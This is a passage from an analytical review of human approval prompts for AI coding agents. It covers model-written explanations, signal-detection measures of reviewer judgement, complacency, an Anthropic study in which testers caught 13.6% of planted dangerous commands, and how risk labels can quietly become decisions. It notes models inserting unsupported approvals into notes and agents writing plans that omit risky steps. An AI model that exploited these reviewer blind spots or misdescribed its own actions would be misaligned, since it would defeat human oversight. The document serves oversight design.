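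Neither measure helps much when the analyser can't classify the command. The rendering then consists of a warning and a line of shell code, as would happen for 87.0% of normal commands in Weng's test. Many reviewers can understand only the model's explanation. The designer can withhold it and leave these reviewers to guess, or show it and accept that they will often decide based on unverified text. The combination therefore suits deletions, payments and messages, whose main effects code can list, better than scripts and unfamiliar programs.

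## Do explanations help people tell safe actions from dangerous ones?

When an agent asks to run a script or an unfamiliar program, a model's explanation may be the only part of the approval prompt that the reviewer understands. Its value depends on how well it describes the action and how it affects the reviewer's judgement. Researchers usually study these separately, and a good result on one doesn't guarantee the other.

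### Right about the main point

The closest measurements of accuracy come from tasks in which models explain code, command options or tools, rather than an agent's pending shell command. In several of these tasks, models describe the main point correctly more often than they describe everything.

*Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) had four models explain security vulnerabilities in 251 functions, most of them in C. Of the 986 explanations scored by hand, 928 (94.1%) got full marks for correctness, but only 878 (89.0%) got full marks for comprehensiveness, which covered the explanation's quality and whether a developer could act on it. Most of this difference came from Gemini 3 Flash. It was correct about as often as the best model, Claude Haiku 4.5, but its explanations fell short on comprehensiveness almost three times as often (17.7% against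 6.4%).

The gap was much larger in *Evaluating the Use of LLMs for Documentation to Code Traceability* (2025), where models explained how documentation relates to code. Every model was at least broadly right more than 97% of the time, but most gave a complete and precise explanation less than 58% of the time. Incompleteness accounted for 30.0% of the faulty explanations on average. An explanation that mentions `./build` but omits `../shared-cache` would probably count as broadly right on this kind of scale. The models tested are old, so current ones may do considerably better.

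In *Caruca* (2025), a model was tested only on the syntax of shell commands. It read the documentation of 120 commands and listed the options and arguments that each one accepts. It got 116 commands entirely right. Three of the four errors involved missing or spurious options, and for `dir`, the model left out an option that controls how the command treats symlinks. `dir` only lists files, but when a command copies or deletes files, its treatment of symlinks can determine which ones it affects. The two graduate students who prepared the answer key also made mistakes, disagreeing in 16 places before they rechecked the documentation.

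Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had a model label what agents' tools can do, such as send, spend or delete, from each tool's name, description and input format. On 100 tools the model had not seen, its labels matched human labels for the main action in 90.0% of cases, but for the full set of actions in only 69.0%. Some disagreements may be extra labels rather than omissions, and Yan deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools.

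These averages may make an explainer look better than it is in practice, because a gate sends reviewers commands that do something unusual rather than a random sample, and the unusual part is often a side effect. The cleanup command, for example, needs approval only because of its second path. An explainer that describes main effects well and side effects poorly will therefore do worst on the facts that triggered the approval request.

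Models sometimes also add claims that the record does not support. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) studied the notes an agent writes for itself when its conversation grows too long to keep. In 0.1% and 1.3% of cases, two small open-weight models wrote notes that included an unsupported approval. These are lower bounds, since Chu's readers checked only the notes that a simple filter had flagged. One note recorded a colleague's conditional approval of a change, although he had since withdrawn it. An explainer that reads the agent's transcript could make a similar mistake and tell the reviewer "You approved this cleanup earlier". Such an error might be rare, but it would remove the reviewer's main reason to check.

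As with `./cleanup.sh`, an explainer can't describe a script whose contents it hasn't been given. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports and counts 31 in which the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on files. A model that sees only `python3 setup.py`, a command from the reports, can describe what setup scripts usually do, but this one may do something different.

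Asking users whether an explanation is accurate is a poor way to find these errors. In *Explaining GitHub Actions Failures with Large Language Models* (2025), 82.6% of the developers who rated explanations of failed automated builds agreed at least partly that the explanations were accurate. But people can notice an omission only if they already know the missing fact. A reviewer who never learned about the cache would have rated the explanation of the cleanup command as accurate.

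### Better judgement or fewer refusals

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) measures an explanation's value as people's accuracy with it minus their accuracy without it. This is a sensible start, but accuracy depends both on how well reviewers distinguish dangerous actions from safe ones and on how readily they refuse actions of either kind. Signal detection theory provides a separate measure of each.

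Let H be the share of dangerous actions that reviewers refuse and F the share of safe actions that they refuse. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(.50) = 0, z(.84) ≈ 1 and z(.16) ≈ −1. Then

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

Signal detection theory assumes that each action gives the reviewer some impression of danger, and that the reviewer refuses when this impression passes a threshold. Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the average impressions that dangerous and safe actions make. It is 0 if the reviewer refuses both kinds equally often. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold. When c is 0, the reviewer approves dangerous actions at the same rate as they refuse safe ones. A higher c means the reviewer is more reluctant to refuse.

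The numbers in this table are invented. The last three columns apply the same rates to 1,000 actions of which 10 are dangerous.

| Prompt | H | F | d' | c | Dangerous actions approved | Safe actions refused | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | .50 | .20 | .84 | .42 | 5 | 198 | 79.7% |
| Reassuring text | .30 | .09 | .82 | .93 | 7 | 89 | 90.4% |
| Informative text | .70 | .10 | 1.81 | .38 | 3 | 99 | 89.8% |

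In the first row, z(.50) is 0 and z(.20) is −0.84, which gives d' = 0.84 and c = 0.42. The reassuring text leaves d' almost unchanged and raises c. This is the simplest form of explanation bias, in which reviewers refuse fewer actions, both safe and dangerous, without getting better at recognising danger. The informative text more than doubles d' and hardly changes c.

The reassuring text would rank first on accuracy alone, because nearly all the actions are safe and the text prevents many unnecessary refusals. But reviewers who read it approve more than twice as many dangerous actions as those who read the informative text. A product team that measured only accuracy, or only complaints about blocked work, could easily pick the wrong version.

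A change in c can be useful even if d' stays the same. If an action can't be undone, an explanation that makes reviewers more willing to refuse may prevent enough harm to justify the extra refusals. The designer needs both c and d' to know which effect the explanation had.

### When the model is wrong

*Show me the evidence* (2026) defines overreliance to include accepting an AI system's output when it is incorrect. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested whether explanations help people avoid this. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law-school admission test. They chose the items so that the AI's accuracy, 84% on the reviews and 65% on the logic questions, was about the same as an unaided person's. Each condition had around 100 participants. Some worked alone,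 some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and the rest also saw an explanation, either highlighted text in the review or a short argument for an answer.

On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time on their own, 89% when they saw the recommendation and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of the recommended answer. Explanations did not significantly change overall accuracy on any of the three tasks.

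This flat average combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, the explanation improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could already spot the AI's mistakes on that task and learned to rely on the AI less.

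Participants still liked the explanations. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw explanations selected by an expert found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its recommendation and confidence.

People with AI help did better than either people or the AI alone, which supports keeping a person involved in approvals. But the people and the AI were about equally accurate to begin with. In the earlier experiments that Bansal and colleagues reviewed, the AI was more accurate than the people and did better alone than with them, which supports letting a model approve actions instead. In one of these experiments, people detected deceptive reviews with 51.1% accuracy alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, while the AI alone scored 87.0%.

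Bansal and colleagues' study used a text classifier that predates today's language models. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a larger comparison using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. It covers 3,957 questions related to AI safety, with 416 raters and at least three ratings per question in each condition. Some raters had no help, while others saw either up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale, or a list of subtasks that Gemini had mostly filled in.

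The raters' majority answer was right on 62.5% of the questions without help, 61.7% with candidate answers and 64.5% with subtasks. But on the questions that the assisting model got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with candidate answers and from 36.2% to 21.8% with subtasks. People are useful as a check on a model mainly when they catch its errors, and these raters caught fewer of them with the model's help.

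Giving raters alternatives did little to prevent this. Sonnet's candidates appeared in random order and without its confidence, so nothing marked its top choice. But when that choice was wrong and another candidate was right, raters who picked a candidate chose the right one only 11% of the time on a test of deception and 16% on a test of conversational preferences.

In one task, which resembles an approval decision, raters judged whether a household robot should carry out a plan or refuse it. On detailed unsafe plans, accuracy fell from 89.7% without help to 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with subtasks. Accuracy on safe plans rose, but Shi and colleagues don't give the figures. H and F therefore both fell, as they did with the reassuring text in the invented example, but without a value for F we can't calculate whether d' also changed.

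People who took advice from Sonnet became more permissive, which makes sense because Sonnet was more permissive than unaided raters. On plans with explicit objects and actions, the unaided raters refused 48 unsafe plans that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that they accepted. An overcautious explainer might have the opposite effect.

The evidence has serious limits. Shi and colleagues can't show that they assigned raters to conditions at random, and only 11 people rated the robot plans without help. The assistance also mostly gave raters answers, whereas an explainer is supposed to describe an action and let the reviewer judge it.

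Help didn't reduce accuracy on every task. When raters judged whether an AI agent's recorded behaviour was suspicious, individual accuracy was 56.0% without help, 64.8% with candidate answers and 68.6% with subtasks. The uncertainty ranges overlap, and at least one of the official answers looks doubtful, but long agent records may be hard enough to judge that people benefit from help.

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness—Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (Si et al., 2024) reports a finding about fact-checking that fits the other results. For approvals, the exception matters most, because an obviously confused explanation gives the reviewer a reason to look at the command, while a convincing one may not.

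### Experiments with approval prompts

A limited search of research preprints found no trial that gave people the same agent approval prompt with and without an explanation written by a language model. The closest is the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, in which 80 volunteers used four versions of a prompt. Their counts make it possible to calculate d' and c for each version:

| Approval prompt | H | F | d' | c |
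|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | .45 | .08 | 1.26 | .75 |
| Description and exact arguments | .57 | .10 | 1.45 | .56 |
| Also the user's instructions and a log | .68 | .13 | 1.60 | .35 |
| Same facts, organised around the consequence | .76 | .14 | 1.77 | .19 |

With each addition, volunteers became better at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones and also readier to refuse. Both contributed to the result. If volunteers had become readier to refuse by the same amount but no better at telling the requests apart, they would have approved about 33% of the unsafe requests and refused about 21% of the harmless ones. They actually approved 24% and refused 14%.

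The sample is too small to estimate d' precisely. Even if every decision were independent, each value would have a standard error of about 0.2, and the rise from 1.26 to 1.77 would be slightly less than two standard errors of the difference. Decisions by the same person are not independent, so the true uncertainty is larger.

Volunteers also found more information more work to review. On a standard workload questionnaire, they scored 27.3 with the short description and 43.0 with the most detailed prompt, a difference that may affect whether they could keep reviewing for a whole day. Stating the consequence did not reduce unsafe approvals when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 such unsafe requests with the statement and the same number with the plain log. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too short to explain such a chain.

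Hossain and colleagues, whose volunteers saw only correct statements, call for a study that tests whether people notice when summaries are deliberately wrong or incomplete. This would be the most useful missing experiment on language-model explainers. It would need to include at least three versions of each prompt (one with no explanation, one with a complete explanation, and one with an explanation that omits the dangerous part) and report H and F for each.

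Yan's user study is larger, but it compared ways of reviewing actions and didn't vary how the prompts described them. Its 113 participants, who had no software background, approved each action, had a model review the actions, or wrote their own rules in advance. The prompts described each action without recommending approval. Among people who wrote rules, 148 actions beyond the user's original request went ahead, and people had approved 133 of these at a prompt. A plain description evidently doesn't ensure that people compare an action with what they asked for. Quoting the original instruction beside the action, as Hossain and colleagues' more detailed prompts did, might help more than adding another sentence about the action.

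### Explanations that are easy to check

In some experiments, explanations reduced overreliance. Vasconcelos et al. (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people decide whether to check an AI's advice by weighing the effort against the benefit. On hard tasks, people used the explanation and relied less on wrong advice than people who saw only the AI's prediction. When the explanation was harder to understand, people used it less and overreliance rose. Paying people more for correct answers also reduced overreliance.

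This account would explain why the same feature can help one reviewer but not another. An experienced developer can check `rm -rf ./build ../shared-cache` in a few seconds, so an explanation saves little effort. A chain of ten commands is hard to check unaided, so an explanation could help if it reduced the work. A line beside each command, listing what it reads and changes, lets the reviewer check one step at a time. With a paragraph of fluent prose, the reviewer would still have to decode the whole chain to test the explanation.

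An explanation may save people time without helping them check an AI's work. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged whether AI-generated answers were correct. They used either the full source document, passages that a search tool had retrieved from it, or a language model's explanation of whether the source supported the answer. People with retrieved passages judged as well as those with the full document, and did so faster. The model's explanation also made people faster, but they relied on it too much and became less accurate. Long answers could make this worse.

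With the retrieved passages, people didn't have to search for evidence but still had to judge it themselves, whereas the explanation gave them a judgement. An approval prompt can also show either evidence or a judgement. If an agent proposes `make clean`, a program could display the lines of the recipe that delete files, or a model could write "Safely removes generated files". The quoted lines let a reviewer check what would be deleted, but they won't help someone who can't read them. A model's translation could therefore appear beside each line, where a reader with some knowledge of the shell can compare the two.

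Shi and colleagues report another experiment, by Jain and colleagues (2026), in which people checking facts relied on AI more appropriately when they saw its search results and evidence but not its conclusion. Codex's discontinued explainer did nearly the opposite by putting a coloured risk level above the command. Designers could show a risk level after the facts, or leave it out when the rendering already makes the danger explicit.

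Hossain and colleagues report that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) tested an interface that helped people find mistakes in agents' records faster but also increased their false confidence. If a tool reliably points to one kind of problem, people may assume there are no others.

### Stated uncertainty

The evidence for showing a model's confidence is weaker. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, people did better with a recommendation and a confidence score than they did unaided, and adding explanations brought no significant further improvement. But every recommendation came with a confidence score, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the score.

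Bansal and colleagues also tried an explanation that adapted to the AI's confidence. The explanation always supported the AI's preferred answer, and when confidence was low, it also gave the case for the alternative. People agreed with low-confidence answers less often, as intended. Their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly, perhaps because doubting the AI's answer is easier than finding the right one. This may be less of a problem in an approval prompt, where a doubtful reviewer can refuse and ask the agent for more information.

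A model's stated uncertainty helps only if it is higher when the model is wrong. In Shi and colleagues' data, Sonnet's stated confidence is higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one about 73% of the time. The figure for Gemini is 68%, and guessing would give 50%. Stated confidence therefore carries some information, but many wrong answers will still come with high confidence.

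Saying specifically what is unknown avoids part of this problem. Hossain and colleagues' monitor can report that it lacks the evidence to judge an action, and it did so for six of the 13 violations it failed to detect. A prompt that displays "unknown" in those six cases gives the reviewer a reason to investigate, whereas a monitor forced to choose might have labeled those actions safe. An explainer could similarly state that it hasn't seen the contents of a script. Fixed code can make that statement reliable, because it can track which files the program passed to the model.

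### Judging before reading the advice

The order in which people see information may also matter. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, report that cognitive forcing functions can reduce overreliance. These interface features make people think about a problem before they accept advice, for instance by asking for their own answer first. Shi and colleagues suggest testing this approach for AI oversight but didn't test it.

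For the cleanup command, the prompt could show the command with the question "Does this delete anything outside the project?" before it reveals the explanation. Fixed code can check the answer, since the gate has already compared the paths with the workspace boundary. A reviewer who answers "no" would find out they were wrong before approving. Claude Code's old Ctrl+E explanation also let people see the command first, but they didn't have to commit to a judgement before reading the explanation.

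Asking reviewers to commit to a judgement works only for those who can form one from the command. Someone who can't read the command would have to guess, which is unlikely to improve the decision. The extra question also takes time at every prompt, so a designer would probably reserve it for irreversible actions.

The experiments give the most support to explanations that make an action easy to verify, and some support to presenting facts before any verdict. Stating uncertainty looks useful when it identifies a specific gap in knowledge, but the evidence for a general confidence score is mixed. For example, an explanation of the cleanup command might read: "Deletes `./build`, which holds compiled output, and `../shared-cache`, one level above the project. I have not checked whether other projects use the cache." The reviewer can match each path to the command and see what remains unknown,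 without being advised to approve.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* suggests testing people without explanations first, then choosing explanations that supply what they lack. If reviewers already recognise `./build` but overlook the two dots in the second path, they don't need a sentence about build output. The explanation should start with the location of the cache.

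## Does a reviewer's attention last?

An explanation does not help a reviewer who has stopped reading, even if it starts with the location of the cache. In a study Anthropic published in August 2026, people who had already answered 50 or more approval prompts refused only about one in twenty dangerous commands. But people early in a session refused only about one in six, so fatigue explains just part of the problem.

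### Why checking declines

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed studies of people working with automated systems and decision aids. They found that automation complacency, the decline in checking when a system has usually been right, arises when other tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It affects both experts and beginners, and simple practice doesn't eliminate it.

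At an approval prompt, the agent is the system that has usually been right, since nearly everything it proposes is harmless. An explainer can build a similar record. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article in the health-care trade press, cites a finding that people are less likely to question automation once they perceive it as reliable at least 70% of the time. The reviewer's own work is the competing task. As *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out, the person approving an agent's actions is also using the agent to get something done.

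Careful checking looks like a waste of time when dangerous commands are rare. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and a proper check takes ten seconds. A reviewer who checks every command spends nearly three hours on checks per dangerous command. If that command would delete a cache that rebuilds itself in ten minutes, skipping the checks is reasonable. If it would destroy a day of a colleague's work, the checks are worth the time, but the benefit goes to the colleague, not the reviewer. Skipping a check has no visible consequence 999 times out of 1,000, so reviewers have little chance to learn that they should have looked.

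Complacency is different from being misled by a particular explanation. "Deletes build output to free disk space" can mislead an attentive reviewer on the first prompt of the day, and better wording can fix that. It wouldn't help with a complacent reviewer, who would approve the cleanup command without reading the explanation, even if it were "Deletes a shared cache outside the project".

Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, studied what happens when a decision aid fails for the first time after working correctly many times. Sometimes the aid gave wrong advice, which tests for automation bias, and sometimes it gave none, which tests for complacency. An explainer can fail in either way, by misdescribing a command or by giving no warning about it. Parasuraman and Manzey regard automation bias and complacency as overlapping,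 because both depend on where people direct their attention.

### The study with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. The vendor recorded each tester's answer, and Anthropic compared the answers with auto mode's verdicts on the same commands.

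Of the 1,053 dangerous commands, the testers caught 143 (13.6%) and auto mode caught 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers refused six that auto mode allowed, so both caught 137 (143 − 6) and neither caught 110 (1,053 − 137 − 800 − 6).

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
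| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both the tester and auto mode, together they would have caught 943 (89.6%), only six more than auto mode alone. Catching those six would have meant keeping all the prompts.

People might still be worth keeping if they caught the dangers that a model misses. In this study, testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed (5.2%), compared with 137 of the 937 that it blocked (14.6%). If the testers' misses had been independent of auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. The commands that auto mode missed were apparently harder for people to catch too. By contrast, in the invoice project that Handschuh and colleagues describe, the model and the code checks mostly missed different invoices.

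The table is good evidence against adding a reviewer who answers every prompt the way these testers did, but other reviewers might add more or less than the testers' 0.6 percentage points. Someone who receives five prompts a day might refuse more dangerous commands than the testers did, while someone who knows that a model has already checked might refuse fewer. The testers also had no private knowledge of the project, such as who else uses a shared cache.

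### Limits of the study

The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Complacency would produce this decline, but most of the misses need another explanation, because even at the early rate throughout, the testers would have caught only about 179 commands instead of 143. Some testers may have formed a habit of approving in their earlier work with agents, some may not have understood the command, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment mattered.

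Fatigue may not explain the whole fall either. Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized the position of the dangerous prompt. Testers who worked fast and approved readily may have reached 50 prompts more often. They would then make up more of the late group, and the catch rate would fall even if nobody's attention had declined.

Another missing number is how often testers refused safe commands. Suppose they refused 3% of safe commands early in the session, when they caught 17% of dangerous ones. Their sensitivity (d'), which measures how well they told dangerous commands from safe ones, would be about 0.9. If they still refused 3% of safe commands later, when they caught only 5% of dangerous ones, d' would have dropped to about 0.2, which is little better than guessing. If they refused only 0.5% of safe commands by then, d' would be unchanged and the testers would just have become more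 reluctant to refuse anything. Clearer prompts might help with a loss of sensitivity but would do less about reluctance to refuse.

Anthropic also sells the alternative to manual review, and it published the study in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The article calls the participants "professional testers", but the chart caption that Willison quotes calls them "paid developers". This matters because a tester who can't read shell commands may miss a danger while paying full attention. None of the participants had a stake in the code, which may have made them less careful than usual. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful, so the 13.6% could be too low or too high for ordinary work.

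The 89% figure for auto mode applies to clearly dangerous commands. *Measuring the Permission Gate* tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests and found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported, partly because auto mode did not check some file edits.

The study compares a model's decisions with those of people answering ordinary prompts. Anthropic reports no condition in which testers saw text from an independent explainer, so the study can't show how they would have done with a model's advice.

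Yan's participants did much better than Anthropic's testers. The 34 people who approved each action separately blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond their request. But each session had only 18 prompts, and seven of those were for out-of-scope actions. Frequent problems and short sessions should both make people check more, although the two groups' tasks differed too much to attribute the whole gap to either one.

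### What approval rates show

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that people scrutinise plans but click through prompts.

A high approval rate is weak evidence of inattention. If one prompt in 100 deserves a refusal, a perfectly attentive reviewer approves 99% of prompts. The rise from 93% to 97% means the share of refusals more than halved, but this drop could have happened because users became less careful, because the agent proposed fewer bad actions, or because different people were using the product.

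The rejection rates for prompts and plans would probably differ even if users gave both equal attention. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers, who said they intervene when an agent misunderstands the task, chooses an unsuitable approach or changes more than they requested. These are good reasons to reject a plan, but they rarely apply to a prompt to approve a command that runs the tests. Users may also reject a plan just to ask for a better one.

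Developers' own accounts give Anthropic's reading some support. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote often approved at least one type of action without close review. These developers can evidently pay attention, but they direct it at the code, where a deleted cache would not appear.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests. Respondents could choose several answers:

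| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Check requests to write, delete or gain privileges more carefully | 76.6% |

One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". The last row suggests that people may save their attention for risky requests. An average over all prompts would hide this. But this evidence is self-reported, and about 86% of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command.

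Users also do some checking outside the approval prompt. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites usage data from Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt agents more often. The approval rate doesn't count these interruptions. They can stop an agent heading in the wrong direction, but a deletion may finish before anyone reacts.

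### Fewer prompts, sorted by risk

Telling reviewers to pay attention is unlikely to work. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or concerning practices approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. This may be because people who use agents heavily hear about more incidents and also get more used to approving actions.

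A more promising idea is to ask for approval less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two hypothetical guards for the same agent. One asks its reviewer five times, and the reviewer reads each request carefully. The other asks so often that by the three-hundredth harmless action the reviewer is approving requests out of habit, and then approves a malicious one.

Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of how good the sorting has to be. Suppose a gate sends a share *s* of dangerous commands to rested reviewers, who catch 17% of them, and lets the rest run. The reviewers then catch *s* × 17% of all dangerous commands. Testers who saw every command caught 13.6%, so the gate has to send reviewers 80% of the dangerous commands to match them. Below that share, the harm from missed commands outweighs the benefit of better attention. Neither arrangement offers much protection unless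 rested reviewers can catch much more than 17%.

Too many prompts can lead users to stop reviewing actions altogether. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 of the 290 incident reports involved users who approved actions automatically. Some of these users allowed everything to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

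Yan directly tested the effect of showing people fewer prompts, and the result is less encouraging. In one group, a model allowed eight of the 18 actions and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven that were out of scope. These participants spent about 12 seconds per prompt, compared with eight in the group that answered all 18. Yet they approved 46.1% of the out-of-scope actions, while the other group approved 40.3%. The difference may be due to chance, but there is no sign that fewer prompts improved their judgement.

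Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so this experiment can't rule out a benefit over a full working day. Many of the approvals probably weren't lapses of attention. In both groups, more than 80% of people let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which they hadn't asked for but may have welcomed.

A third group wrote standing rules in advance and blocked about 20 percentage points fewer out-of-scope actions than the group that answered every prompt. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves, and they approved two-thirds of the out-of-scope actions they saw. Writing the rules may have made them feel protected. Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control, so how safe people feel is a poor guide to which design works.

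### Approving whole plans

Reviewers may pay more attention to a plan because it usually arrives before they have turned to other work. The *Singapore Consensus* lists plan review as one way oversight can go beyond a choice between approving and rejecting. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirmations during a task to a single one at the end. That supports asking at sensible points, but the experiment measured people's preferences rather than how well they catch problems. The 39% rejection rate doesn't show how well they catch problems either, since nobody has reported how many of the rejected plans were dangerous.

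The main drawback is that the acting agent writes the plan, so the reviewer is approving the agent's own account of what it will do. A reviewer would probably approve a plan to "remove build output to free disk space", which doesn't mention the cache. If that approval covered every later step, the cleanup command would run without another approval prompt.

A designer can avoid this by having the agent list the paths it intends to change, asking the reviewer to approve the list, and using fixed code to compare each action with it. Deleting `./build` would then need no further approval, while `../shared-cache` would trigger a prompt with the reason "not in the approved plan". The reviewer would see few prompts, each about a departure from the list they had already read. This wouldn't help with scripts whose effects the code can't determine.

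### Planted prompts and rotation

Anthropic's method could also become a routine test. A team could occasionally replace the text of an approval prompt with a dangerous command and make sure that nothing dangerous runs if the reviewer approves. With 100 such prompts and a true catch rate of 14%, the team would usually measure its rate to within about seven percentage points. Planted prompts would also make dangerous commands a less rare sight for reviewers, which might keep them checking. No published trial appears to have tested whether this works for agent approvals.

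The planted commands would have to look like real mistakes. If they are all as blatant as deleting the whole disk, reviewers may learn to recognise tests and still miss a second path after `./build`. A team with an explainer could test whether reviewers still read the command by planting an explanation that leaves out the second path.

Rotation gives the approvals to a fresh person after a while. The testers' falling catch rate is a reason to try this, but Anthropic doesn't report whether the rate recovers after a break, and even the early rate was only 17%. A dedicated reviewer would have no competing task but would know less about the project. A developer working alone has nobody to hand the prompts to.

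Adding reviewers would be an inefficient way to make up for low attention. If each person independently caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, two would catch about 25%, and about 15 would be needed to match auto mode. Real reviewers would do worse, because they tend to miss the same commands and may rely on each other. Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation bias can affect teams as well as individuals.

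### Does an explainer add to the reading load?

An explainer that writes 25 words on every prompt adds 2,500 words over 100 prompts, or about ten minutes of reading. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took 16.3 seconds with a short description and 33.2 seconds with a longer one organised around the consequence. At those rates, 100 decisions would take about 27 minutes with the short description and 55 with the longer one. The longer version helped volunteers recognise unsafe requests, but each volunteer answered only 12, so the experiment can't show whether anyone would keep reading through 100.

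An explanation can also save time. The Cursor user who asked for an "Explain" button was already stopping to look up commands elsewhere. For a familiar command such as `npm test`, though, an explanation only adds text to read. Showing explanations on request, or only for commands the reviewer hasn't seen before, would keep most of the benefit with less reading.

Hossain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people accepted consent dialogs out of habit when the dialogs resembled familiar boilerplate. Reviewers could also start approving agent actions out of habit if the explanations all follow the same pattern.

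A designer could instead show the model's text only when it has a warning to give. Suppose the model behind auto mode had placed a warning on the 937 commands it blocked and left the decision to the testers. If they had heeded a share *p* of those warnings and still caught the same six commands without one, their catch rate would have been

(937*p* + 6) / 1,053

If the testers had heeded half the warnings, they would have stopped 45% of the dangerous commands, more than three times the share they actually stopped. False warnings should be uncommon, since the classifier blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in Anthropic's internal test. But reviewers would soon learn to treat a prompt without a warning as safe, and 116 of the dangerous commands would have carried no warning. To match auto mode's 89%, the testers would have had to follow more than 99% of the warnings, leaving the decisions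 almost entirely to the classifier.

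## When does advice become the decision?

If the testers in Anthropic's study had followed nearly all of the classifier's warnings, the log would still show 1,053 human decisions, and the designer could truthfully say that the classifier had made none of them.

Having no vote is a fact about the code: no function turns the model's output into a verdict. It doesn't follow that the model has no power over the outcome, because that also depends on what reviewers do with its output. A reviewer who approves whenever the risk label is green produces the same results as the line

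if risk == low: allow

A designer can stop some kinds of influence by changing the code, but separation in code can't stop influence that works through the reviewer's beliefs.

### Queues, buttons and skipped prompts

Suppose a developer's agents send 60 approval requests at once, each request expires after an hour, and the reviewer can answer 40 in that time. If the explainer's risk level sets the order of the queue, it also determines which 20 requests expire. In a system that fails closed, those 20 actions never run, and no person has looked at them. The explainer is then part of the approval decision, even if its designer thinks of the sorting as a convenience.

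An "approve all remaining" button would have the opposite effect. A reviewer who reads the top 15 requests and clicks it lets 45 actions run unread, and the model's ranking determines which 45. Fixed code can prevent both problems by sorting requests by arrival time or by the gate's reason for requiring approval. Reviewers will still be more tired when they reach the end of the queue, but the model's mistakes won't determine which requests are there.

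A preselected button can also hand the decision to the model. Suppose the program highlights Allow when the model's risk label is low and Refuse when it is high, and the Enter key presses the highlighted button. A reviewer who always presses Enter then gives the model's verdicts. Cloudscape advises designers not to preselect approval for risky actions, but that doesn't help if a model determines which actions count as risky. A typed confirmation has the same problem if it appears only for commands the model has rated high-risk. Fixed code should therefore lay out the prompt using only the gate's result. A default that is the same for every action may still push reviewers towards one button, but the model can't change which one.

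The label can also become the decision later. Suppose a team finds in its log that reviewers approved 99.5% of commands labelled low-risk, and stops asking about them. The explainer now approves those commands, although nobody changed it or tested it for that job. The 99.5% is poor evidence that the label is accurate, because most commands are harmless anyway and the reviewers saw the label before they answered, so their approvals partly reflect its influence. To test the label, the team would need verdicts from people who hadn't seen it.

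When the code keeps the label out of the gate's inputs, the team can still choose to use the label to skip prompts, but doing so requires a visible change.

### Labels and omissions

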